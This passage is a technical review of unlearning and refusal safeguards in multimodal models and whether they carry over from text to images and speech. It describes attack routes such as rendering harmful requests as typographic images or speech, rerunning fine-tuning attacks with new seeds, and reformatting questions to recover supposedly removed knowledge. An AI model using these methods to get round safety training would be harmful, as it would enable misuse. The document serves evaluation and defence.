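Refusals learned from text carried over poorly to pictures, though transfer from pictures to text was somewhat better. Both results involve refusals, so the difference between refusing and forgetting can't be the whole explanation.

The breadth of the target may matter more. UNLINK-VL requires a model to stop answering questions about particular subjects while still answering questions about related subjects. To apply such a refusal to a picture, the model has to identify the subject exactly. Harmful requests fall into broad topics such as weapons or fraud, so a rough idea of what an image shows may be enough to trigger a refusal. In research on speech, a poor internal transcript was enough to classify a news story by topic but not to answer common-sense questions, which fits this explanation. Researchers could test the explanation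 by using the same method to make a model refuse either a whole topic or scattered facts within it.

How late a model recognises its input could add to the difference. LLaVA-1.5-7B recognises pictured subjects late in its processing and recalls over a third fewer facts from pictures than its original backbone does from names, yet text unlearning made it refuse nearly all FigStep images. If the model decides whether to refuse in its last layers, where Balaji and colleagues found the largest changes, it could recognise a subject late and still refuse. Unlearning that acts on the early layers where factual recall begins would miss a subject recognised after those layers. This explanation combines results from separate experiments, and nobody has shown that factual unlearning acts mainly on the early layers.

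The images also differ in content. Printed words might produce internal states closer to those from typed text than a portrait would, but this alone doesn't ensure transfer. Few of the new answers that Kulshreshtha and colleagues taught Qwen3-Omni through typed questions carried over to printed ones, perhaps partly because the model had trouble reading them. A better test would be to repeat the UNLINK-VL questions with the words "Taylor Swift" printed in the picture in place of her face. The fact, the model and the training would stay the same, so any difference would come from having to recognise her.

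In both studies, unlearning from images trained the models on typed words as well as images, while the text-unlearned models did no unlearning on images. This could help image unlearning carry over to text, whether the target is a fact or a behaviour.

Even for facts, unlearning doesn't always carry over in the same direction. In PPU-Bench, unlearning trained on image questions carried over to text questions when it targeted only sensitive facts about each person, but not when it targeted everything about some people.

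## Can unlearning be made to hold across text, images and speech?

If text unlearning doesn't hold when the input is an image, a developer could confine the unlearning to different parts of the model, add images to the training, or try to keep the hazardous material out of the weights altogether. The table lists the main proposals.

| Remedy | What the developer needs | What researchers tested it on |
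|---|---|---|
| CrossInf | A forget set in one modality and about 50 examples in another | Harmful requests |
| Joint unlearning | Forget sets that include both pictures and text | Harmful requests and facts about invented people |
| Stochastic Meta-Unlearning | Pictures during a preparation stage, then text alone | Labelling memes |
| Multimodal View Training | Spoken and printed versions of every typed question | Facts about invented authors |
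| Filtering before training | Control over all the training data | Biology questions, in text only |
| Distillation after unlearning | Enough computing power to train a second model | Hazardous knowledge, in text only |

Only Multimodal View Training, which improved forgetting for spoken questions in Qwen3-Omni, comes with a test on speech.

### Choosing where to unlearn

Balaji and colleagues reasoned that some parts of the backbone matter more than others for transfer between modalities, and that unlearning would carry over better if it changed only those parts. Their method, CrossInf, treats each adapted matrix in each layer as a separate block, such as the adapter on the attention query projection in layer 15.

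CrossInf starts with 100 examples from the forget set and 50 examples in the other modality, which serve as probes. For each example and each block, it computes the gradient, which shows how training on that example would change the block's adapter. An adapter consists of two small matrices, and CrossInf keeps only the size of the gradient for each matrix, so every example gives two numbers per block. It combines them into a score for block $b$:

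$$S_b = \sum_{i,j}\left|\,g_i^{\top} C_b^{-1} f_j\,\right|, \qquad C_b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} f_j f_j^{\top} + \lambda I$$

Here $f_j$ is the pair of numbers for forget example $j$, $g_i$ is the pair for probe $i$, $n$ is the number of forget examples and $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. The formula adapts influence functions, which estimate how training on one example would change a model's loss on another. A high score is meant to show that unlearning in this block would strongly affect the other modality.

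CrossInf then ranks the blocks, applies the three-term loss to the top $k$ per cent and freezes the rest. Scoring took 75 to 108 seconds per model, or 4 to 9 per cent of the training time.

The score ignores the direction of the gradients, so a forget example and a probe could push a block's weights in opposite directions and still produce a high score. Dividing by $C_b$ also largely cancels the size of the forget-set gradients when $\lambda$ is small, so the score depends mainly on the relative size of the probe gradients. CrossInf may therefore select blocks that respond strongly to the other modality, even if the two modalities don't share them. A comparison with randomly chosen blocks would show whether the score matters, but Balaji and colleagues don't report one.

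The table shows success rates in per cent for typed requests after unlearning on images, first with every block trained and then with CrossInf.

| Model | Blocks trained by CrossInf | Classifier | Refusal matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Top 50% | 13.9 → 1.4 | 40.3 → 43.1 |
| InstructBLIP | Top 30% | 2.8 → 0.0 | 3.1 → 5.9 |
| IDEFICS | Top 30% | 9.7 → 0.0 | 31.9 → 27.8 |

With CrossInf, the number of flagged replies from LLaVA fell from ten to one out of 72. This is probably a real improvement, because two runs of ordinary unlearning left ten and twelve. The IDEFICS result is less convincing, since ordinary unlearning left only one flagged reply when Balaji and colleagues ran it a second time. Whether CrossInf made IDEFICS more useful is also uncertain. The model scored 31.7 per cent on ordinary questions about pictures with CrossInf, compared with 11.5 per cent after the first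 run of ordinary unlearning and 28.5 per cent after the second.

LLaVA failed to refuse slightly more often with CrossInf than without it. Balaji and colleagues attribute this to nonsense replies. If they are right, the model may also be unable to answer harmless typed questions. They checked usefulness only in the modality used for unlearning, so a model that answered everything in the other modality with nonsense would have passed their check.

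### Does the best setting flatter the method?

Balaji and colleagues also used CrossInf for text unlearning and tested the models on their varied typographic images. The success rate measured with the classifier fell from between 16.3 and 39.4 per cent to zero for all three models. The share of images that the models failed to refuse depended heavily on how many blocks the training changed.

| Model | All blocks | Top 10% | Top 30% | Top 50% |
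|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.2 | 76.0 | 47.1 | 62.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 57.7 | 13.5 | 63.5 | 42.9 |
| IDEFICS | 64.4 | 98.1 | 22.1 | 3.8 |

The headline results of 47.1, 13.5 and 3.8 per cent use the best setting for each model. The main experiments used different settings, which Balaji and colleagues describe as applying in both directions. With those settings, the figures are 62.5, 63.5 and 22.1 per cent, and InstructBLIP refuses less often than it does after ordinary unlearning. Balaji and colleagues chose the best settings using the same pictures on which they report success, but a developer would have to choose before knowing what attackers will send. The rates also vary erratically as the number of blocks changes, so a new set of pictures might favour different settings.

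The classifier's result hardly depends on this choice. It flagged 1.9 per cent of LLaVA's replies when CrossInf trained the top 10 per cent of blocks, and no other replies at any CrossInf setting. This makes the improvement more credible, but it also suggests that training fewer blocks might matter more than training the right ones. Some harmful answers may remain even where the classifier flagged none. It misses about half of unsafe replies, so a true rate of 3 per cent would have had roughly a one-in-five chance of producing no flags on a test of this size.

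CrossInf uses probes from the other modality to determine which weights to change, so a developer with no examples in that modality couldn't use the method. Balaji and colleagues still present it as a way to make single-modality unlearning sufficient, because the model never trains on the probes. Their description doesn't make clear whether the 50 probes are separate from the test requests.

Yao and colleagues got strong forgetting on memes with only 50 pairs of pictures and text in the training mixture. Fifty examples are easy to produce, so a developer could simply train on them. A fair test of CrossInf would therefore compare it with ordinary unlearning that has the same 50 examples in its training set.

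### Unlearning on text and pictures together

A model trained on both modalities can still learn to respond to only one of them. In *SafeEraser*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) built a safety benchmark of 3,000 pictures and 28,800 questions with answers. Its forget set pairs harmful pictures with questions meant not to reveal the danger on their own. They applied four unlearning methods to LLaVA-1.5, then tested it on harmful pairs it had not seen and on harmless pictures paired with questions from the forget set.

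All four methods almost eliminated harmful answers, but the models also failed to answer any of the questions about harmless pictures. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models had unlearned the questions instead of the harmful knowledge. They added a training term, Prompt Decouple loss, that pairs the same questions with harmless pictures and the original model's normal answers, so the model has to use the picture to determine whether to answer. The table gives percentages for the seven-billion-parameter model before and after adding this term, with the average score on general tests in the last column.

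| Method | Harmful answers | Harmless pictures not answered | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 0 | 64.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 → 1.5 | 100 → 28.5 | 15.3 → 28.2 |
| Gradient difference | 1.6 → 0.5 | 100 → 28.0 | 26.1 → 50.7 |
| Ascent with a KL penalty | 1.2 → 2.8 | 100 → 28.9 | 37.7 → 58.3 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.1 → 0.2 | 100 → 30.3 | 63.7 → 64.4 |

Chen and colleagues call the third column a refusal rate, but it seems to include meaningless replies, since the gradient ascent model never explicitly refused a harmful request.

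Preference optimisation gave the best combination of safety and general ability. In this study, it trains the model to refuse harmful requests and uses no gradient ascent, so it is closer to refusal training than to removal. Even with the extra term, the model failed to answer nearly a third of the questions about harmless pictures. Chen and colleagues tried role-play, poetry and image attacks on some of the models, and none succeeded more than 5 per cent of the time. Their main experiments don't include typed requests without a picture, retraining attacks or a comparison with text-only unlearning, so they can't show whether joint training made the unlearning effective.

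Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues (2024), in *CLEAR*, made that comparison for facts. They gave each of TOFU's 200 invented authors generated photographs and taught a LLaVA model about all of them. They then trained it to forget 20 authors using text, pictures or both. Their forget score combines three measures of how well the model still knows the material, using questions and captions for pictures. Lower scores mean more forgetting. The score was 0.35 before unlearning and 0.19 for a model that had never learned about those authors. The retain score, which should stay high, started at 0.51.

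| Method | Text only, forget / retain | Pictures only, forget / retain | Both, forget / retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "I don't know" | 0.39 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.45 | 0.33 / 0.46 |
| Three-term loss | 0.40 / 0.46 | 0.37 / 0.50 | 0.33 / 0.48 |
| DPO | 0.42 / 0.45 | 0.23 / 0.49 | 0.28 / 0.47 |
| NPO | 0.29 / 0.51 | 0.24 / 0.43 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

Dontsov and colleagues conclude that joint unlearning outperforms training on one modality, but their results are mixed. Joint training worked best for the first two methods in the table, by small margins. DPO produced the most forgetting when training used pictures alone, and joint training with NPO destroyed the knowledge the model was supposed to keep. The differences may also be unreliable, because another table in the study gives forget scores of 0.25 for the three-term loss and 0.22 for DPO under what appears to be the same joint training.

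The text-only results are more consistent. When tested with pictures after unlearning with three of the four methods, the model seemed to know the forgotten authors at least as well as before. The exception was NPO, which produced some forgetting from text alone without lowering the retain score. One of the other three methods was a version of the three-term loss that Chakraborty and colleagues had found very effective against harmful images. Dontsov and colleagues argue that the earlier study may have overestimated unlearning because its datasets measure whether a model suppresses harmful output, not whether it has lost specific knowledge.

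Yao and colleagues provide a clearer comparison for unsafe requests because they kept the total number of examples fixed. They applied unlearning to LLaVA-1.5 using three mixtures of 441 examples from VLGuard, each with 341 examples in one form and 50 in each of the other two. The table shows the percentage of replies that were refusals or irrelevant.

| Main form in the mixture | Unsafe requests | Safe requests |
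|---|---|---|
| Pictures with questions | 36.2 | 17.0 |
| Pictures alone | 39.4 | 21.1 |
| Captions with questions | 57.2 | 31.5 |

Training on captions gave the most protection but also made the model less useful for safe requests. Mixing captions and pictures doesn't always help. With 1,000 examples, an even split between the two blocked 46.6 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 58.8 per cent for captions alone. This suggests that much of the large gain from adding 500 pairs to 1,000 captions came from the extra training.

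### Preparing a model for text-only unlearning

Liu and colleagues proposed a way to use pictures in advance so that later unlearning needs only text. Their method, Stochastic Meta-Unlearning, prepares the backbone by repeatedly rehearsing the unlearning. In each rehearsal, it takes four steps of text-only unlearning, puts the changed backbone back into the vision-language model, and measures how well the whole model has forgotten the target and kept everything else when given pictures. It then adjusts the weights from which the rehearsal started:

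$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta - \beta\,\nabla_{\theta}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pictures}}\big(U^4(\theta)\big)$$

$\theta$ denotes the starting weights, $U^4$ the four steps of text unlearning and $\beta$ the step size. The gradient passes through all four steps, so the method searches for starting weights from which text unlearning will also work on images. The encoder and the connector stay fixed. The preparation can include several randomly chosen targets, so that the model isn't prepared to forget only one.

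The table shows how accurately the prepared models labelled memes with pictures after unlearning, in per cent.

| Model and dataset | Forgotten memes | Retained memes | New memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, hateful memes | 20.8 | 72.3 | 65.2 |
| InternVL3, hateful memes | 18.2 | 83.4 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, COVID-19 memes | 2.6 | 81.0 | 68.6 |
| InternVL3, COVID-19 memes | 8.4 | 69.4 | 62.2 |

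These results preserve more ability than the standard methods did in the same experiments, but some was still lost. Before unlearning, what appears to be the Qwen model correctly labelled 92.6 per cent of the retained hateful memes and 80.8 per cent of the new ones. Afterwards, those figures fell to 72.3 and 65.2 per cent.

The scores on the forgotten memes may also be too low to represent real forgetting. The hateful-meme task has only two labels, so random guessing would be right about half the time. A model that scores 20.8 per cent must usually choose the wrong label or fail to give a valid one. If it had never seen those memes, it would probably have labelled many of them correctly, as it did with other new memes before unlearning. The method may therefore have trained the model to avoid the right answer without removing its ability to work that answer out.

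For a developer, the main attraction would be preparing a model once and then handling new deletion requests with text alone. Liu and colleagues found that forgetting usually carried over when they changed the target after the preparation stage. The hardest case was Qwen on COVID-19 memes with pictures, where accuracy on the new target rose. The preparation also worked when they rehearsed with gradient difference and then unlearned with NPO or RMU. However, it requires much more computation than a single round of unlearning. They also tested only meme labelling, and did not test harmful requests, typographic images or retraining attacks.

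### Keeping hazardous material out of training

Every remedy so far starts with a model that has already learned the unwanted material. *Deep Ignorance* tried to prevent the learning by using two filters to remove documents about hazardous biology from the training data. For the first filter, a language model listed technical terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of those terms and stayed in the training data without further checks. A small classifier could then check the rest for documents to remove. The filtered models withstood up to 300 million tokens of adversarial fine-tuning.

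The stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list caught, which was 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final stage. A weaker version used the classifier in the final stage, which reduced the share removed there to 5.0 per cent. The full process needed less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

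The researchers trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The models are small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and were trained only until the unfiltered version could answer half of the WMDP biology questions. A larger model might be better at working out the missing knowledge from ordinary science.

The models in *Deep Ignorance* accept only text, so the study couldn't test whether the filtering would hold for images or speech. A developer could turn one of them into a vision-language model by attaching an image encoder and training the combined model on images and text. A filter that searches text files for technical terms would miss a scanned journal page, a labelled diagram or a recorded lecture, even if they contained the same information as the documents it had removed. If the developer trained the combined model to transcribe scanned pages, its language model would learn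 to predict the sentences that the filter had kept out.

This could make the filter much less effective even if hazardous material were rare. In a multimodal training set of one trillion tokens, 300 million is only 0.03 per cent. A model might learn less from such material when it is spread thinly through the training set than when it is concentrated in a fine-tuning attack, but the resistance measured for text still might not hold. A developer could transcribe the recordings and extract the words from the pictures, then filter both. That would still miss hazardous material that was transcribed wrongly or that a picture shows without words.

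Filtering also can't stop a model from using hazardous information supplied in the request. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models could still do this, for example when a search tool provided the information. A photograph of a textbook page might have the same effect in a model that can read pictures. The paper also found that circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's activations on harmful text, complemented filtering, but none of the defences tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with information in the request. Because circuit breaking is trained on text, it could have the same difficulty with pictures as text unlearning.

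### Copying an unlearned model into new weights

Filtering does not help a developer whose model has already learned the hazardous material. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a more lasting way to remove it. They first trained a model to imitate the outputs of one that had never encountered the unwanted material. A few steps of fine-tuning still brought the unwanted capability back, even though matching such a model's outputs would seem to be the ideal form of unlearning. Two models can therefore give the same outputs while their weights contain different knowledge.

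Lee and colleagues then trained a student model with random initial weights to imitate an unlearned model, which is called distillation. The student acquired the desired abilities but not the unwanted ones. Its initial weights contained no hidden knowledge, and the teacher's outputs didn't supply any.

UNDO is an unlearning method that takes less compute than training a large model again from random weights. It unlearns the model, adds noise to a copy of its weights, and trains the noisy copy to imitate the unlearned model. The noise damages all of the copy's knowledge, including what unlearning had only hidden, and the training should restore only what still appears in the unlearned model's outputs. UNDO made unlearning harder to reverse on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

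Lee and colleagues studied language models, so their results don't show whether distillation would also remove knowledge that only a picture or a spoken question brings out. Developers of multimodal models already use distillation for unlearning, but the methods that Sarwar and colleagues describe mainly guide a student model towards safe outputs. This might not remove knowledge that the student can still use in another modality.

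The choice of distillation inputs would matter a great deal. Suppose a developer unlearned hazardous knowledge in text and then used both text and pictures to train the student. If the teacher still gave hazardous answers to some pictures, the student would learn them. Using only text would avoid this, but the developer would then have to train the student to work with an image encoder, and unfiltered pictures in that training could bring the hazardous knowledge back.

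UNLINK-VL would be a good first test. Researchers could unlearn its facts from text, distil the backbone using text alone, and reconnect it to the image encoder with training data that omits those facts. If the new model still recognised the people and places in a picture but failed to answer questions about the unlearned facts, distillation would have removed something that text unlearning alone did not.

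## What can a safety test on one kind of input establish?

A developer may unlearn a harmful behaviour in text, see the model pass a text test, and conclude that the danger is gone. That conclusion could mean any of the claims below, listed from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't comply with typed requests | Typed requests in many wordings, styles and languages, also given to the original model | A style of typed request that works |
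| It doesn't comply through any input the product accepts | The same requests in every modality and in mixtures, with a check that the model can read them | An answer to a picture or a recording |
| It lacks the capability | Retraining attacks, and comparison with a model that never learned the material | Recovery after training on unrelated data |

A test that uses only ordinary wording doesn't fully establish that a model is safe even for typed requests. Passing it is also little evidence that the model is safe with pictures, as Liu and colleagues found with UNLINK-VL. A model that refuses harmful requests in every kind of input may still have the capability that unlearning was meant to remove.

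Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, doubt that unlearning can support the claim about capability at all. They distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge. A model that has forgotten a particular software exploit might work it out again from basic programming knowledge, which nobody would want to remove. Questions about the forgotten exploit would not reveal this. Barez and colleagues therefore want evaluators to test whether a model can combine its remaining knowledge to restore what was removed. They consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning, because a deletion request names specific data. Their paper is a review whose examples of models rebuilding a capability are mostly hypothetical, so it does not estimate how often this happens.

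### How a safeguard can look stronger than it is

The text test itself may also be misleading. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined two safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning by people who have the model's weights. One of them, Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), unlearns knowledge about biological weapons and then trains the model to make that knowledge hard to restore by fine-tuning.

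TAR's developers reported that two fine-tuning attacks left the model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions near chance, while a third raised it to about 45 per cent. Qi and colleagues repeated each attack five times with the developers' code, changing only the random seed. The best run of every attack exceeded 60 per cent, close to the model's accuracy before unlearning. The published figures were accurate, since they fell within the range of the new runs, but an attacker could have recovered much more accuracy by rerunning the attack with different seeds.

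Another of their experiments changed only how the question was presented, which resembles a change of modality. An early version of TAR scored close to 25 per cent, the guessing rate, when evaluators compared the probabilities it gave to the letters A, B, C and D. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the underlying model's chat format, let TAR write a full reply, and had GPT-4o or a person identify the answer. Accuracy rose above 45 per cent. A later version of TAR no longer had this weakness but was far too sensitive to harmless biology questions.

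Averaging results across attacks can also hide failures. TAR's main result was an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset. An attacker needs only the most effective attack, so the defence's worst result matters more than its average.

Qi and colleagues recommend that developers limit their claims to a stated threat model. They compare this to safe ratings, where TL-15 means that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could similarly claim only that an unlearned model refused 600 typed requests in six styles from someone with query access. This is a weaker claim than saying that the model has forgotten how to help with crimes, but a test could support it.

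### A test plan for text, pictures and speech

Suppose a developer has unlearned several harmful topics in a model that accepts text, images and speech, and wants to claim that it won't comply through any of them. The full design is a grid:

| Version of the model | Typed request | Printed in a picture | Spoken request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Unlearned on text | Same modality | Text to image | Text to speech |
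| Unlearned on images | Image to text | Same modality | Image to speech |
| Unlearned on speech | Speech to text | Speech to image | Same modality |

A developer who has already chosen text unlearning needs only the first two rows to test the product. The other rows would help the developer decide which modality to use next time.

The developer could start with 600 harmful requests, 100 in each of six styles, such as plain, academic and fictional. Each request would be typed, shown as printed text in a picture, and recorded as speech, with identical wording so that only the modality changes. Disguised spelling would need a separate test, because the disguise disappears when someone reads the request aloud. The pictures should use several fonts, and the recordings should use several voices.

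The original model has to be tested on all of these requests too. If it complies with 40 per cent of the typed requests and 30 per cent of the printed ones, and unlearning cuts those figures to 2 and 12 per cent, then compliance has fallen by 95 per cent in text but only 60 per cent in pictures. Pictures have gone from 10 points less effective than text to 10 points more effective, a relative gain of 20 points. Nobody could tell from the 12 per cent alone whether unlearning had worked badly on pictures or had hardly affected them.

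Two controls guard against a misleadingly low rate. Testers should ask the model to transcribe harmless sentences in the same fonts and voices, to check whether it can read and hear the requests. They should also give it about 300 harmless requests in each modality, including some on subjects close to the unlearned topics, to check whether it still answers them. Without these controls, a model could get a perfect safety score by refusing every picture.

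Printed and spoken requests don't cover everything a user can send. Three modalities can appear alone or together in seven combinations, and an attacker might type a question that is harmless by itself but dangerous when paired with a photograph. The developer therefore also needs to test requests that are harmful only when the two parts are combined, with controls that present each part alone.

At least two automated judges should score every reply, since refusal matching and safety classifiers make different mistakes. People should then check the replies that either judge flagged and a random sample of those that both passed. If they read 300 passed replies for each modality and find nothing harmful, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the passed replies in each modality are harmful. Three modalities would require reading 900 passed replies.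 This is more work than researchers have usually done, but it is feasible, since the three annotators in the study by Balaji and colleagues produced 750 labels between them.

The developer should also keep some styles hidden from whoever tunes the unlearning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on safety tests of one of the company's models, describes a similar precaution. Half the prompts in each of its fixed jailbreak tests came from an automated attacker that had not generated any of the model's training data.

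Finally, the developer should repeat the unlearning at least three times, because two apparently identical runs can give quite different results. The safety claim has to rest on the results of the one model that will go into the product, but the other runs show how much chance might have affected those results. Testing the original model and three unlearned ones on the matched requests and harmless controls would produce 10,800 replies.

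### What does a clean result rule out?

Suppose the model refuses all 100 requests in one style. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

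If a model passes all 100 trials of a test, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3 per cent. A model that fails 3 per cent of the time would still pass all 100 trials about once in 21 attempts.

The limit is higher if the judge misses harmful replies. If it detects a share $R$ of them, a clean result is compatible with a harmful-reply rate as high as about $3/(nR)$. The table gives this limit in per cent for a perfect judge and for judges with Llama Guard's detection rates, overall and on unlearned models, from the study by Balaji and colleagues.

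| Requests with no flagged reply | Perfect judge | Catches 51% | Catches 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 11.4 |
| 600 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A model with a failure rate of 3 per cent can still be vulnerable, because attackers can try repeatedly. If every attempt has an independent 3 per cent chance of success, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI accounts for this in its tests with attackers who adapt over several turns by counting the model as successful only if it withstands all of a given number of attacks.

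The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble the ones attackers will send. But once attackers find a style that works, they will keep using it. Balaji and colleagues describe a set of 90 typographic images in 11 styles, or about eight per style. Even if a model refused all eight images in a style, its true failure rate for that style could be as high as 31 per cent. The plan above therefore has 100 requests in each style, and the developer should report the results for each style separately.

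### When might a text test be enough?

If a product accepts only text and the company keeps the weights private, an attacker can't send the model a picture, so a good text test covers every kind of input the product accepts. The same is nearly true of a product that transcribes speech before passing it to the model, although the developer should still test typical transcription errors. The text test is no longer enough once the company adds image uploads or uses the same model in another product.

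Other products have defences besides unlearning. A company might filter all inputs to keep harmful pictures from reaching the model. OpenAI describes such a filter for its image-generation tool. The filter checks all text and image input and blocks generation if any of it violates policy. A similar filter could screen inputs to a model that answers questions.

The filter helps less if it fails on the same requests as the model. Suppose the filter misses 10 per cent of harmful pictures and the unlearned model answers 16 per cent of them. If these failures are unrelated, only 1.6 per cent of the pictures get past both. If the model answers every picture the filter misses, the figure is 10 per cent, and unlearning adds no protection beyond the filter. Failures are more likely to overlap if developers trained both defences mainly on text. Developers should therefore test the filter on the same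 grid as the model, and then test the two together.

Barez and colleagues also see unlearning as one part of a broader system, but they warn that it can weaken other safeguards. A model may need some knowledge of a danger to recognise it. For example, if a developer removes detailed knowledge of security vulnerabilities, the model may become worse at avoiding them in the code it writes. Similarly, a model that no longer knows why an object is dangerous could fail to recognise that a picture of it is harmful.

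Even incomplete unlearning could make attacks harder. Qi and colleagues accept that the safeguards they broke may still do this in some cases, and that protection against accidental misuse is worthwhile. If the success rate falls from 40 to 4 per cent, the average number of independent attempts needed for a harmful answer rises from 2.5 to 25. This could matter a great deal if the company suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests, but very little if an attacker can automate the attempts unnoticed. The extra attempts also matter only if the attacker has no easier route. Turning a typed request into a picture takes a few seconds, so suppression that works only in text adds almost nothing to the effort of attacking a model that accepts images.

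### Why open weights weaken these defences

Qi and colleagues point out that a developer's moderation, monitoring and access controls don't apply when people run a model's published weights on their own computers. Anyone with the weights can also remove an input filter, make unlimited attempts and fine-tune the model.

Developers can easily extend a text-only model to accept other kinds of input. InstructBLIP used a trained connector to attach an image encoder to Vicuna-7B, an existing language model, without changing the language model's weights. Someone could do the same with an unlearned text model, and the combined model would accept a kind of input that the original developer never tested.

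An attacker probably wouldn't add a new encoder to recover harmful behaviour, because fine-tuning is simpler. Qi and colleagues found that training on just 100 harmless examples largely restored harmful answers in a model protected by Representation Noising, the other safeguard they studied. Accidental recovery may matter more. A company could download an unlearned text model, add image input for ordinary reasons and bring back some of the harmful behaviour without noticing. The original developer's text results would still be correct, but they wouldn't apply to the new product. Balaji and colleagues unlearned models that already had image encoders, so their experiments don't show how much harmful behaviour would return if an encoder were added afterwards.

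A developer who publishes weights therefore needs evidence about what the model can do, even if it accepts only text. That evidence should include results from fine-tuning attacks with several random seeds and settings, and ideally from tests with an added image or speech encoder.

### What do the EU code and developers say?

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Its main provisions on testing are in the *Safety & Security Chapter*. Companies that sign the code commit to evaluating their models "in the modalities relevant to the systemic risk". The code also lists the ability to process several modalities as a possible source of such risk.

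The code doesn't specify which modalities are relevant to which risks, or require a company to use images to test a safeguard it applied in text. However, other provisions support such testing. Evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out a model's capabilities as the people likely to misuse it, and almost anyone can put a request in a picture. The more a company relies on a safeguard, the more thoroughly it must test it, including against jailbreaks and fine-tuning. Companies must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for considering a model safe would no longer hold. Adding image input to a model tested only in text would be an obvious example.

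Much of the test plan above would also fit the code's examples of good evidence, which include large samples, repeated runs under varied conditions and reports of how often human annotators agree. The code's examples of safety measures include filtering training data, filtering inputs and outputs, and training models to refuse. They don't include unlearning, but the list is open-ended, so a company could still use unlearning.

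The code covers only part of the problem. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Many of the ordinary crimes in unlearning datasets may therefore fall outside the chapter's scope. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, with another year for models released before August 2025.

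OpenAI reports image tests separately. It tested GPT-6 Astra on disallowed requests that combine text and images, and measured how often the model responded safely. Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did slightly worse on hateful content, but the difference was not statistically significant. As with JailbreakV, the typed words alone could have prompted a safe response.

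The company tested the model without the additional safeguards it uses in the product, so these results cover one layer of protection. The company also cautions that the absence of failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

OpenAI's safety claim for cybersecurity relies on training that makes the model harder to jailbreak, together with classifiers and monitoring. It can't depend on the model having lost the relevant capability, because OpenAI rates that capability as "Critical" under its own safety framework in the same document. The hypothetical company in Balaji and colleagues' scenario does rely on unlearning.
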